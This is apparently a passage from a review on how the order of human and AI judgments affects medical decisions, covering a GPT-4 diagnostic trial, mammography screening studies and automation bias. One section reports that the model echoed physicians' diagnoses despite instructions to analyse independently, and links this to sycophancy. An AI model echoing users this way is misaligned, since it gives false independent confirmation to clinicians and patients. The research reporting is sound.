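Language models have made the question of order more pressing, since they can offer a full diagnosis before the doctor has thought about the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they had to list three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, choose a final diagnosis and propose up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

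In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the model the case and could read its analysis before writing their own. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using conventional resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. They then gave the model the case and their answers, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers. In both groups, the model could also compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis.

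The AI-first group scored 85% on average. The physician-first group averaged 75% with conventional resources alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, but part of that improvement could have come from taking a second look. The difference of 3 percentage points between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of physician-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of 10 points.

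The difference was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), which is evidence against the view that the person should always go first. But the model working alone did about as well on these cases as the physicians it was helping. When an AI's answers are mostly right, being pulled towards them mostly helps, as it did for the pilots who saw the good northern route. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's analyses, so we can learn little from the trial about which order is better when the model is wrong.

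Reading the AI's analysis also helped the physician-first group a lot, raising their scores on the actionable decisions by 14.9 points. They improved in 36% of cases and got worse in 8%. The improvements were often large, while nearly all the declines were by a single point on a four-point scale. In total, they gained 102 points and lost 13. Still, in the 8% of cases that got worse, a physician had written a better answer and then abandoned part of it, so committing to an answer first doesn't fully protect people from commission errors.

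Results in a clinic could differ because the written cases gave physicians all the facts, which they would normally have to gather by questioning and examining the patient. The format may also favour a language model, because its training text probably included many similar cases. Six physicians, all in the physician-first group, did not always follow the procedure, and some gave the model the case without their own answers. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, a source of hypotheses rather than proof of clinical benefit.

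### Sticking with one's own answer

A person who commits to an answer first can also become too attached to it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's estimates with the image, while the other recorded provisional answers before seeing the estimates and could then revise them.

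The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's estimates agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed an answer that differed from the AI's. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of the advice they rejected was correct. But the radiologists who saw the estimates from the start diagnosed only marginally better, because they also followed the AI's mistakes. For findings critical or life-threatening to the animal, seeing the estimates early had very little anchoring effect.

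In the formula for AI as critic, committing first lowers *g*, the share of false flags that the person acts on, but also *u*, the share of correct flags that the person acts on. Which effect matters more depends on how accurate the AI is. Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with lay people, whose results are also mixed. One found that committing first made predictions slightly more accurate, another found no difference, and a third found that people relied less on wrong advice.

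Physicians in the Everett trial seem to have been more willing to revise than the radiologists. Of the 43 in the physician-first group, 14 asked the model nothing beyond the required step, yet all 14 changed some of their answers. One possible reason is that the model gave them written arguments, while the radiologists saw only a probability and a mark for each finding. The tasks also differed. A physician can add a diagnosis to a list without admitting a mistake, but a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse a decision. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find reversals difficult and regret them more, even when they lead to better results.

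### When the model sees the person's answer

Everett and colleagues also found anchoring in the opposite direction. They instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering anything the physician had written, but during the sessions they noticed signs that it wasn't doing so. They then randomly sampled 58 analyses, half from each group and matched by case, and checked how often the model's own list of diagnoses contained all three that a physician had initially proposed.

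The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% (one case in 29) when it had not. The gap was smaller for next steps, where the model's recommendations included all of the physician's in 52% of cases when it had seen the answers and 24% when it had not. Everett and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the sample covered only two of the six written cases, but the gap in diagnoses is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

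An AI critic that has read a person's work may therefore repeat its conclusions. The model in this trial offered five diagnoses, so a list that repeated all three of the physician's had room for only two new ones. Some of the repeated diagnoses were no doubt reasonable, and we can't tell from the overlap figures how often the model repeated a mistake. But a physician who sees the same three diagnoses on the model's list may take them as independent confirmation, when the model has partly copied them.

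There are at least two likely causes. A language model produces each word of its answer from all the preceding text, so an instruction to ignore the physician's diagnoses does not remove them from that text. Training may also contribute, because developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to rate agreement favourably. Everett and colleagues link their finding to models' tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy. They ran the trial between December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

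Echoing does the most damage when the person is wrong. In the earlier prescription example, the critic flags 70 of the doctor's 100 errors, and the doctor fixes 80% of those, or 56. Suppose reading the doctor's plan leads the critic to accept a fifth of the errors it would otherwise have flagged. It then flags 56 errors instead of 70, and the doctor fixes about 45 instead of 56. A test in which the critic solves the same cases without seeing anyone's answer wouldn't measure this loss, because the loss occurs only when the critic reads the doctor's plan.

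Echoing might also explain part of the AI-first advantage in the Everett trial. Physicians in the AI-first group received an analysis that their own views had not influenced, while those in the physician-first group often received one that leaned towards what they had already written. The trial therefore unintentionally varied the quality of the advice as well as the order.

### Committing separately before comparing

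Hiding each answer until both are complete would remove both kinds of anchoring. The doctor writes down a diagnosis and plan, and the model analyses the same patient record without access to them. The software then shows the two answers side by side, and the doctor makes the final decision. Two radiologists follow the same principle when they read a mammogram independently.

Everett and colleagues intended their system to work much like this, but neither group kept the physician's and model's judgments fully separate. In the AI-first group, the physician could see the model's answer before writing one. In the physician-first group, the model received the physician's answers together with the case. The trial therefore doesn't show how well it works to have each commit to an answer separately, but it does show that developers should not rely on an instruction to keep a model independent. Software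 can enforce the separation by sending the model only the patient's record, saving its answer, and sending the physician's answer in a later request. It could also make sure the comparison appears, since the model left it out in 10% of physician-first cases.

Separate commitment works best for faults that show up as a difference between two answers, such as a wrong diagnosis or dose. In Irandoust's terms, the model becomes a comparative critic, so it will also flag differences between two equally good plans. It can't find a contradiction within a report it hasn't read. To review a report, a model could first answer the main question independently and then read the person's text for other faults. The first answer would remain on record even if the model later changed its assessment to agree with the author.

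The extra time was modest where researchers measured it. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who recorded provisional answers took no longer than those who did not. In the Everett trial, the physician-first group took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the analysis excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the gap was a statistically significant 92 seconds, or about 15%. But everyone in both studies had to fill in a full set of answers. A doctor who would otherwise skim and sign an AI's draft would lose much more time by working out a plan first.

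For long tasks, it may be enough for a person to commit first to the few judgements that matter most. A doctor could write down the likely diagnosis and the intended drug before opening a drafted plan, then use the draft for the rest. When the computer does go first, Layton and colleagues suggest that it could show the best route on each side of a storm and leave the choice to the pilot, who would then have to look at the weather to decide. But they warn that pilots might consider only the routes shown and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that one of them is poor.

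A record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer is also useful later. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal that radiologists read each image unaided, document their impression, and learn from cases where they and the AI disagree. A hospital that keeps both answers could also run the audit of shared errors that Amoei and colleagues recommend. The order of work may matter in court as well. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with the researcher Michael Bernstein, discusses new research suggesting that jurors' views of who is responsible for a missed diagnosis can depend on whether a radiologist using AI reviewed the images once or twice.

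## AI as one of two readers in mammography

Many breast-screening programmes had two people read each mammogram long before AI. They also record the cancers that appear later, so researchers can check whether a flag was correct even when nobody acted on it.

### Double reading and arbitration

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes how two readers check mammograms in the UK. The National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. The first reader, a radiologist or another trained specialist, looks at the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A second reader also decides whether to recall her. If neither wants to, she gets a normal result.

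If either reader wants to recall the woman, the case may go to arbitration. Other readers review the images, any earlier mammograms and the first two readers' notes, then make the final decision. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every case that either reader wanted to recall. A recalled woman has further imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy.

The second reading isn't always independent of the first. At four of the five British screening services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision. The second reading also adds only a small number of cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which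 double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In a programme that finds 5 per 1,000, that is about 9% more cancers for twice as many readings.

An AI can replace one of the two readers or sort the images by risk. It can also act as an author, reading the images first and marking them for a person to check. As a critic, it can warn a radiologist who has just judged an image normal, or read each case after two people have read it.

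Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms was in use well before modern AI. This older computer-aided detection (CAD) made many false marks. Warren and colleagues cite a 2005 British study in which it made 1.59 false marks per examination, while the Google system they tested made 0.12 per examination on women without cancer. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and others in which older CAD was followed by a 34% rise in detection of *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm, but no rise in detection of invasive cancers. Because older CAD also led to more false positives and higher costs, Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

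### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled about 106,000 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could also mark suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more.

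*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers screening found and how many readings it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
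|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group therefore needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found a larger share of the group's cancers. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did rule out an increase of more than 20%, as Gommers and colleagues had designed it to do.

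Sensitivity here is the share of the cancers in the table's first two rows that screening found. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (53 invasive and 23 in situ), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from cancers that would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may well help, since many would have grown by the next screening round. Others might never have done harm, and for those women the AI's better detection would lead to unnecessary treatment.

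MASAI combined several uses of AI, so it doesn't show how well AI works as a critic. The number of readings fell because the AI's scores determined how many readers each examination needed. In the interim results, covering the first 80,000 women, 92% of examinations in the AI group had scores that called for only one reader.

The extra cancers detected are harder to attribute. When an examination had marks, the radiologists looked at it first without them and then with them, so the AI acted as a critic when it marked the images. But the radiologists already knew the risk score, so they had the AI's overall opinion before they looked. Lång and colleagues chose this design to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to look harder at high-scoring images and to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones. They also told radiologists to recall the highest-scoring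 1% of women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the interim results, those women had 136 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. Some of the extra detections may be due to the marks and others to the scores or the instruction, and the trial had no group in which radiologists saw only the marks.

A Korean study comes closer to separating these effects, because only one radiologist reads each mammogram in Korea's national programme, so there was no second reading to drop. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists in this study detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and that recalls did not change significantly. This suggests that AI support can help a reader even without sorting, though this was a cohort study and not a randomised trial. The review also pooled this study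 with MASAI and another Swedish trial but advises against using the result, because the three studies addressed different questions.

### Warnings after a radiologist has judged an image normal

The German PRAIM study included a clearer example of AI as a critic. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, both discussed it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used AI software.

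The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, the software displayed a warning, showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

| | Safety net | Tagged normal |
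|---|---|---|
| Examinations that met the AI's threshold | 3,959 | 154,891 |
| Warnings shown | 2,233 | – |
| Warnings accepted | 1,077 | – |
| Sent to a consensus conference despite the tag | – | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw, and about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them. It will take two to three years of follow-up to establish how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

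Radiologists found the 20 cancers in the other column even though the AI had tagged the examinations as normal. We can't tell from that number how many they missed. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, but the tagged ones were probably easier to read, so the shorter time isn't evidence of complacency.

The software also classed 107,164 examinations in the control group as normal, but radiologists read those with other software. They found 25 cancers, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 among the tagged examinations in the AI group. We would expect a gap like this if the tags made radiologists less careful. But the numbers are small, and radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, sometimes after seeing the tag. In both groups, they also sent about 5% of the examinations classed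 as normal to a consensus conference, which suggests that they were about equally willing to disagree with the AI.

The radiologists' freedom to choose also complicates the study's main result. Some of them read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. After a statistical correction for this, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the correction.

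### Flags after two people have read the image

An AI critic has less to find once two people have judged an image normal. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had AI read the mammograms of 15,356 German women alongside two radiologists, who did not see its output until the consensus conference. The AI's flags added 861 cases to the conferences and led to the detection of 10 cancers in addition to the 105 the radiologists had found. Recalls rose from 689 to 838.

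Two other studies had similar yields. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a workflow in which AI flagged 2,606 cases for an additional review after double reading. The additional review found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports on a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently. The AI flagged 1,886 women whom neither radiologist had flagged, and 19 of them had cancer.

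In these studies, it took between 86 and 109 flags to find each additional cancer, compared with 11 warnings for PRAIM's safety net. One reason is that two readers leave fewer cancers to find than one reader does. Another is that the safety net's threshold covered only 1.5% of examinations, compared with 8% in the study by Lehnen and colleagues.

The extra cancers that an AI finds may also differ from those it misses. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a lower-risk type. Of the 13 cancers that radiologists found and the AI missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are so small that the pattern could be due to chance, and Kelly and colleagues found that the extra cancers their AI detected were mostly high-risk.

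### Replacing the second reader

Replacing a human reader with an AI saves far more work than adding an AI to the existing readers, but the outcome then depends heavily on arbitration. Researchers had mostly simulated arbitration by assuming how arbitrators would respond to an AI's opinion, whereas Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate.

The researchers started with the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016, and excluded about 4,400, mainly because the AI could not process their images. In the human arm, they used the first and second readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of a Google system. They applied each centre's own rule for arbitration, and pairs drawn from a group of 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. In the AI arm, the pair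 first looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms, and then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks together.

The records covered 39 months after each mammogram, so Warren and colleagues could also count interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. The table shows the share of each type that at least one reader flagged, and the share still recalled after arbitration.

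| | Human arm: before | Human arm: after | AI arm: before | AI arm: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Across all three types of cancer, sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. Both figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to three years later. The AI arm was no worse than the human arm on sensitivity or specificity, within a margin of 5 percentage points that Warren and colleagues had set in advance.

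The figures for cancers found at that screening favour the human arm, which starts at 100% because the original readers had flagged all of these cancers. Even so, new pairs arbitrating the human arm dismissed about 26 of the 352 cancers that the original process had caught. Arbitration results therefore depend quite a lot on who arbitrates, with or without AI.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about twice as many later-diagnosed cancers as the human arm, which raised the prospect of diagnosing them up to three years earlier. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. Of the 136 interval cancers, the number flagged fell from about 44 to 12 in the AI arm and from 21 to 8 in the human arm. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

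Kelly and colleagues ran a larger companion study with the same AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women. They estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise detection by about 18%, but they compared cases before arbitration. The reader study by Warren and colleagues suggests that little of the gain would remain after arbitration.

Both studies found that the AI shifts some of the work from reading to arbitration:

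| | Warren and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 45,602 | 115,973 |
| Change in screen readings | −46% | −46% |
| Change in arbitrations | +53% | +60% |
| Estimated change in reader time | −40% | −32% |

The rise in arbitrations depends on which cases a centre sends to arbitration. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose 142%, from 891 cases to 2,158. At the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

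The time estimates assume that an arbitration takes about five times as long as a single reading. On that assumption, the totals that Warren and colleagues report give a saving of about a third, closer to the companion study's 32% than to their own 40%. The work may also fall to different people, since some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate.

In practice, arbitration could rise by more than this. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using older images, mostly from 2016, and it initially flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 4% to 5%. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI's rate fell to 6.7% at one of the two services but only to 10% at the other. A service that had used the system immediately would have had several weeks of extra arbitrations.

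### Correct flags that people dismissed

In the study by Warren and colleagues, the arbitrators overruled 93 AI recalls of women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 were found at that screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. The details only partly support the conclusion that the readers trusted the AI too little.

An AI can be right that a woman has cancer while marking the wrong place. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and Warren and colleagues compared it with the AI's marks:

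| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other places | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only places without the cancer | 36 |

For those 36 women, the arbitrators looked where the AI had pointed and presumably saw nothing that justified a recall. That was reasonable on the evidence they had. A recall might still have found the cancer, since it leads to more imaging, but only by luck. The larger companion study has the same problem, because the AI flagged 25% of interval cancers but marked the cancer itself in only 58% of those cases. A study that counts a flag as correct whenever the woman has cancer therefore overstates how much an AI critic could help.

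The 24 women with a single, correct mark are the clearest missed opportunities. Another 20 had a correct mark among false ones, which may have made the correct one less convincing. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. They were available for 75% of the overruled cases, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI did not use them, but a reader could see whether a spot had looked the same three years before. An unchanged spot is usually harmless, but in some of these women it was not.

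The arbitrators were also right far more often than wrong when they overruled the AI. They rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. If they had accepted every recall they rejected, they would have found up to 93 more cancers but recalled about 2,300 more healthy women. That is one cancer for every 26 extra recalls, compared with one for every five recalls in the AI arm as a whole. Simply telling arbitrators to trust the AI would therefore be a poor remedy.

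Arbitrators also dismiss correct flags from human readers. In the human arm, they rejected about 59% of the flags on interval and next-round cancers, compared with 75% in the AI arm. These cancers are hard to see at the time of screening, whether a person or an AI flags them.

The Swedish trial that Dembrower and colleagues analysed is stronger evidence that readers discount an AI's opinion. In the consensus discussion, readers recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer (19 of 86), compared with 3.4% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag alone (9 of 263).

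These figures don't prove that the panel should have recalled more of the AI's cases. The panel may have correctly rejected all but the few convincing flags, which would also produce a low recall rate and a high share of cancers. To judge its decisions, we need to know how many of the 1,800 women it did not recall had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to examine this once they had data on interval cancers. They also acknowledged that the AI's findings may have been less obvious to a radiologist. Even with the panel's scepticism, the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often as a single radiologist's did (1.0% of flags against 0.5%).

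A better display might help arbitrators tell correct marks from false ones. The system that Warren and colleagues tested showed boxes around suspicious areas but no score, so a mark that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one the AI rated almost certain. They suggest showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each mark, reducing false marks, and letting the AI use earlier mammograms. They also raise the option of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

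MASAI's interim results give some idea of what that last option would involve. Radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women with the highest scores, and 136 of them had cancer. If the clinic had recalled all 490, at least 28% would have had cancer, about the same share as among all the women recalled in the AI group. That would have added 301 recalls, and we don't know whether any of those women had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

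### When the AI reads first

In all of these studies of replacement, the arbitrators received the AI's reading alongside a person's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested the AI as an author, with a person checking its reading directly, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026). Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. One of four other radiologists then saw the boxes, which they could accept, reject or add to, and made the final decision.

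Sossavi and colleagues randomly assigned the first reader and randomly chose whether to tell the second reader if the boxes came from an AI or a person. Each of the four second readers judged both breasts of all 220 women, for a total of 1,760 readings.

The final decision was correct in 80.8% of readings when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The main reason was that the AI raised more false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues set its threshold so that it found about as many cancers as the radiologists did, but its specificity at that threshold was 71.5%, compared with the radiologists' average of 84.5%. The second readers cleared only about half of all the false alarms they received, so many of the AI's remained in the final result.

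With the correctness of the first reading held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, mostly because the second readers were better at rejecting its false alarms. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew that the first reader was an AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. They did not simply defer to the AI, unlike radiologists in experiments by Dratsch and others, who followed wrong AI suggestions. The second readers here had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which may have helped.

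However, the second readers' scepticism also led them to reject 13 correct marks on cancers, all of which came from the AI. Seven of these mistakes occurred when the second readers knew that the mark came from an AI and six when they did not, so this knowledge probably did not cause them. The marks themselves are a more likely explanation. Most of the 13 cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and the AI's boxes may have been too large or too small to draw attention to them.

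The sample limits how far these results apply to screening. Of the 220 women, 85 (39%) had cancer, while Sossavi and colleagues put the rate in ordinary screening at 0.6%. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. When Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to match ordinary screening, the recall rate was 20.8% with the AI first and 16.8% with a radiologist first, compared with about 4% in the London centres. The comparison between the two orders is more reliable than these rates, because the second readers saw the same mix of cases in both. But radiologists who find cancer in four women out of ten have good reason to examine every mark closely, and they might not keep that up through a normal day of screening, when they could read 100 mammograms without seeing a cancer.

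## Why people miss errors in AI output

The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment corrected many of the AI's mistakes. In other experiments, experts have let through errors they would probably have caught working alone. A common explanation is that people trust machines too much, but people can also miss errors when they trust a machine only as much as its reliability warrants.

### When trust is reasonable

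Suppose an AI drafts prescriptions and gets 99 out of 100 right. A pharmacist who knows this approves all 100, including the wrong one. Whether the pharmacist did anything wrong depends on how they checked and how much harm an error could do.

A pharmacist who never opened the patient's record was complacent only if opening it was worth the time. Suppose the AI makes an error in 1% of cases, and a full check takes 3 minutes and always finds the error. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes, skipping the check saves 3 minutes but loses 6 on average, so the pharmacist was complacent. If it wastes 100 minutes, skipping the check loses only 1 minute on average, so the pharmacist had good reason to trust the AI and was unlucky.

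If the pharmacist did open the record, saw that the patient was allergic to the drug, and approved it because the AI had chosen it, that is automation bias. But deferring to the AI isn't always a bias. Suppose the pharmacist alone would be right 90% of the time, each case has two possible answers, and the pharmacist's errors are independent of the AI's. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 11 times out of 12, so a pharmacist with no other evidence should defer. A checker who always defers never changes the result, so to improve on an AI this accurate, the pharmacist needs evidence about the particular patient that outweighs the AI's track record, such as a known allergy.

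*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews several objections to the word "complacency". Neville Moray argued that calling operators complacent blames them for problems that often lie in the tool. Wickens and Dixon argued that people may know a tool is unreliable and still depend on it, because they need their attention for other tasks.

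### Attention and responsibility

Attention is also central to the standard account in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey see automation bias as an overlapping problem that partly depends on the same lapses of attention.

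Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that shows both problems. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

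| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped its users on about 11 events and hurt them on about six, so they did better overall even though they missed far more of the events that it failed to announce. Overestimating the aid's accuracy can't explain those errors, because users estimated that it was right about 81% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time.

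Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But the students reported this feeling after the flights, and the correlations don't show whether it caused the errors. If the aid had freed the students to concentrate on the joystick, as the attention account suggests, they should have followed the target more closely, but they did not.

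Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. The second member of each pair, the co-pilot, also had multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have caught more errors.

People also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, as errors are in a good AI author's work. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which accurate computer marks reduced the effect, but inaccurate marks led people to miss more cancers.

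### Wrong ratings in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often radiologists follow wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. All of the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

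| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates applied to all 40 mammograms in the second set, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. The suggestions alone were 70% correct. The inexperienced radiologists therefore accepted most of the supposed AI's wrong ratings and rejected some of its correct ones.

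Some of the gap between the columns comes from correct suggestions that helped the radiologists, so not all of it is harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the results measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use, and that the first 10 suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. Those suggestions made some trust look justified, but they are weak evidence of reliability, because an AI with a 7% error rate would get 10 in a row right about half the time.

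### When the AI marks nothing

An AI can also mislead people without suggesting anything. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked their eyes. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, among them 14 cancers it did not mark.

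On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found about 10 of them alone and five or six with the AI. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar result from an older experiment, in which Alberdi's group showed mammograms to two sets of readers, one using software and one without it. When the software had missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using it reported one, compared with 46% of those without it.

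Taib's readers looked slightly less at the unmarked cancers. Their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists in a study by Gommers and colleagues spent more time on the areas AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. But the 6% drop in Taib's study seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. More likely, readers often looked at the cancer but judged it differently.

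Alberdi and colleagues describe how this could happen. A radiologist working alone sees a moderately suspicious spot and recalls the woman to be safe. With software, the same radiologist waits to see whether it marks the spot and, when it doesn't, sends her a normal result. The radiologist now requires more evidence for a recall, perhaps without noticing. Alberdi and colleagues found such effects even among readers who said they mistrusted the software, so they don't think complacency explains the effects.

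The same thing can happen with AI as critic. A doctor who writes a plan and gets no flags may assume the plan is fine. Some reassurance is justified, since doctors in the earlier example get 10% of all prescriptions wrong but only about 3.6% of the unflagged ones.

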